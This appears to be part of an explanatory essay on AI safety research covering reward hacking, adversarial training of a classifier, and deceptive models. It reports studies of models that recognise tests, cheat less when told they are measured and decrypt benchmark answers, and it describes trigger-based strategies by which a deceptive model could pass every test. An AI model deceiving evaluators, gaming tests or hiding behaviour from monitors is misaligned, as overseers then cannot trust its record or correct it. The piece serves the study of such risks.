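1. Like other machine-learning systems, the reward model gives some bad answers high scores.
2. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including those answers.
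3. The developer ends up with a chatbot that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Reward models for language models give high scores to some kinds of gibberish, so developers usually penalise the chatbot for writing too differently from how it wrote before training with the reward model.

FAR.AI's researchers apply the argument to any plan in which helper models train or check a main model. They rate the risk as high for reward models and for scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. They think imitating human demonstrations is safer because training doesn't reward the model for fooling anyone, but imitation also limits the model to roughly human performance. Tools that only inspect a finished model are fairly safe too, but a developer who changes the training after every failed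 inspection will gradually select for models that pass.

In the tests of three reward models mentioned earlier, one kind of attack succeeded more often on the larger ones, so making helpers larger may not make them robust enough to solve the problem. FAR.AI's researchers guessed in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

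Critics of the argument reply that people can correct the reward model as training goes on. Suppose the chatbot learns to invent references because the reward model overrates answers that contain them. The developer can ask people to rate a new sample of the chatbot's answers, and then train the reward model on the low ratings they give to invented references. The reward model only needs to be right about the kind of answers the chatbot currently gives. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that the developer has to collect more ratings, and larger models tend to need fewer examples.

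The developer can also limit how hard training searches for high scores. Suppose that once in a million attempts, the original chatbot gives a worthless answer that the reward model scores highly. If the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 0.01% chance that the worthless answer is among them. Unlimited reinforcement learning could make it the chatbot's usual answer.

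Human correction works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Training has already produced a robot that fooled people into thinking it had grasped an object. If raters can't check a long program or a scientific argument, new ratings may reward the same error. The developer would then need AI helpers to check the work, and those helpers would have to be robust. Scaling up reduces the number of ratings a developer needs, but the resulting models also do more work that people can't rate.

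The two sides also disagree about how much harm a fooled reward model does. The critics expect the result to be useless answers, which a company would notice and fix for commercial reasons. Defenders of the argument worry that even briefly rewarding bad behaviour could create tendencies that later training hides instead of removing. The critics are probably right that a company would catch gibberish, but it is less likely to notice subtler errors.

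FAR.AI's researchers prefer designs that still work when helper models, such as the reward model, are vulnerable to attack. For example, after correcting the reward model, a developer could return the chatbot to an earlier version and repeat the training, so that it keeps nothing it learned from the faulty scores. This takes more computation, but the reward model then only has to avoid failing repeatedly under the same attack, rather than resist every new one.

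### A classifier meant never to fail

The Redwood Research project that excited Christiano aimed to eliminate one rare failure altogether. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model continue short story excerpts, and trained a classifier to block any continuation that injured a character. The classifier had 304 million parameters and first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples. The team then attacked it in three ways and trained it on the results:

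1. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier considered very unlikely to contain any.
2. GPT-3 reworded those passages, and the team kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
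|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure but made no visible difference on ordinary text. The test on ordinary text found only two misses, too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate. That rate was already low, mainly because the team set a very strict threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation it judged more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This also blocked about a quarter of harmless text, but readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones.

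The final classifier resisted most attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and attacks that beat it usually beat the earlier versions too. So training seems to have removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. This counts against Alex Ray's conjecture that training against one kind of attack makes others easier, although these attacks were all fairly similar.

Doubling the search time is a modest gain for a system that should never fail. Ten more projects of this size would raise it from 26 minutes to about 440 hours if each one doubled it again, but the first doubling was probably the easiest.

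The team later said its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of an injury, low enough to let the passage through. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of an earlier killing, so the classifier had been trained on few blatant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

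A larger model would probably have done better. Ziegler and colleagues thought the 4,900 examples from the editing tool were too few for a model of this size, and expected much larger models to learn far more from each example. GPT-3 identified the exploding-eyes passage as violent when asked to go through the text step by step, though not when asked directly. But the passage came from an attack on the small classifier, so this result doesn't show how hard it would be to find a passage that fools GPT-3. The team expected larger models to perform substantially better but to leave researchers in "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

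### Failures that are not mistakes

The injury classifier failed mostly because it didn't understand that someone had been hurt. Scale can reduce mistakes of this kind, because a more capable model understands more. The team regretted choosing a task on which a model could fail by accident, since the failures that most worry alignment researchers require competence. For example, an agent has to understand how its monitoring works in order to disable it.

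A deceptive model is the extreme case. It behaves well in training because it has worked out that the developer would change it if it behaved badly there, and it behaves differently once it judges that a situation is real. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) examines why an ordinary search for failures may miss such a model. His standard is that a model should always behave acceptably, which allows honest mistakes but could rule out deception.

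Hubinger begins with a model that fails at random. Suppose it passes m tests and then makes n real decisions, and that the tests are just like real use. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in real use is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million successful tests, the chance of a failure is about 0.1% over the next 1,000 decisions and about 50% over the next million. Testing can therefore provide assurance, but only for far fewer decisions than there were tests.

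Even a deceptive model would be unlikely to pass testing and then misbehave in real use if it could not tell the two apart. Its best strategy would be to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a chance of passing every test. With a million tests and 1,000 real decisions, this would succeed less than 0.04% of the time, assuming that a single failed test exposes the model. But a model that can recognise real use can pass every test and misbehave afterwards, so a perfect test record provides no assurance.

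Testers can try to make their tests realistic, but they can't stage every situation. Hubinger uses an example from Christiano involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had found at the time. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contained those primes. It could check them by multiplying, but a tester would have to factor the number to create the input. A more ordinary trigger could be a news report from a date after the model's training ended. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that behaviour deliberately planted in a model can survive adversarial training, especially in the largest models.

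### Searching with descriptions

Relaxed adversarial training, an idea that Hubinger developed from Christiano's work, makes the attacker's job easier. The attacker no longer has to produce an input that makes the model fail. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. Training penalises the model according to the worst description the attacker can find:

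$$\text{penalty} = \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha)$$

Here α is a description of a situation. If the overseer thinks there is a 2% chance that the situation will arise in real use, and a 50% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Multiplying by the first probability, P(α), keeps the attacker from winning with situations that will almost never arise.

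The difficulty is estimating the second probability. The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can create, so it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger says this might include finding out what the model has learned, which factors most affect its decisions, and, if it plans ahead, what goal it is pursuing. He considers this kind of transparency the core of the problem and thinks the method is unlikely to work without it.

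The overseer must also be trustworthy. Hubinger proposes building it from the model itself, with help from people and extra computation, so that it knows at least as much as the model it examines. But if the model is deceptive, its overseer may be too. To reduce this risk, the developer could build the overseer from an earlier version of the model that they already trust, and return training to the point just before any unacceptable behaviour appeared.

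An overseer can reject a bad model more easily than it can approve a good one. It can reject any model it doesn't understand, but it can approve one only if it is confident about how the model would behave in untested situations. The method therefore needs a model that is capable, safe and easy enough to inspect, and Hubinger calls the existence of such a model the most critical condition. Scale might provide a better overseer, but it also makes the model being inspected larger and more complicated.

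### Whether models recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. The models were asked directly, and they may recognise fewer tests unprompted.

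Models also sometimes do so unprompted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

It is less clear that size is responsible. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activations of 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that a simple formula separated tests from real use better in larger models. It left out the Qwen family, whose results didn't fit the trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen 2.5 and compared more sizes within it. Qwen's scores showed no steady trend with size, and Gemma 2's fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

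Further training may matter more than model size. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an experimental training run, part of a project with OpenAI, that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. If more training for capability generally has this effect, scaling it up would reduce honest mistakes while making deception harder to catch.

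Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved its behaviour, and telling it a false one worsened it. For example, a model that thinks a blocked command is a test of persistence might try to get around the block. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer than it is.

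A newer model may respond differently. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence to its instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a single task and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a model that cheats less when told it is being measured would have a misleading test record. The drop doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is deceptive in Hubinger's sense, since a model may take a mention of measurement as a hint to follow the rules.

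Anthropic's own audits support this. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internals to judge whether recognising a test affected a choice the model made. They found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to another forum user, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. As cheema points out, Anthropic reports little or nothing about whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

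A model's ability to recognise tests matters for training as well as testing. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly against their instructions, for example by lying or secretly doing poor work. In tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But after the training, o3 also mentioned in its reasoning about twice as often that it was being tested. Inserting or removing such remarks changed the rate of covert actions, so part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. Adversarial training carries the same risk if its attacks are easy to distinguish from real use. OpenAI has also reported that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

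*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also describes a possible partial remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. This method can test for some conditional behaviour without a perfectly realistic situation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have for commercial models.
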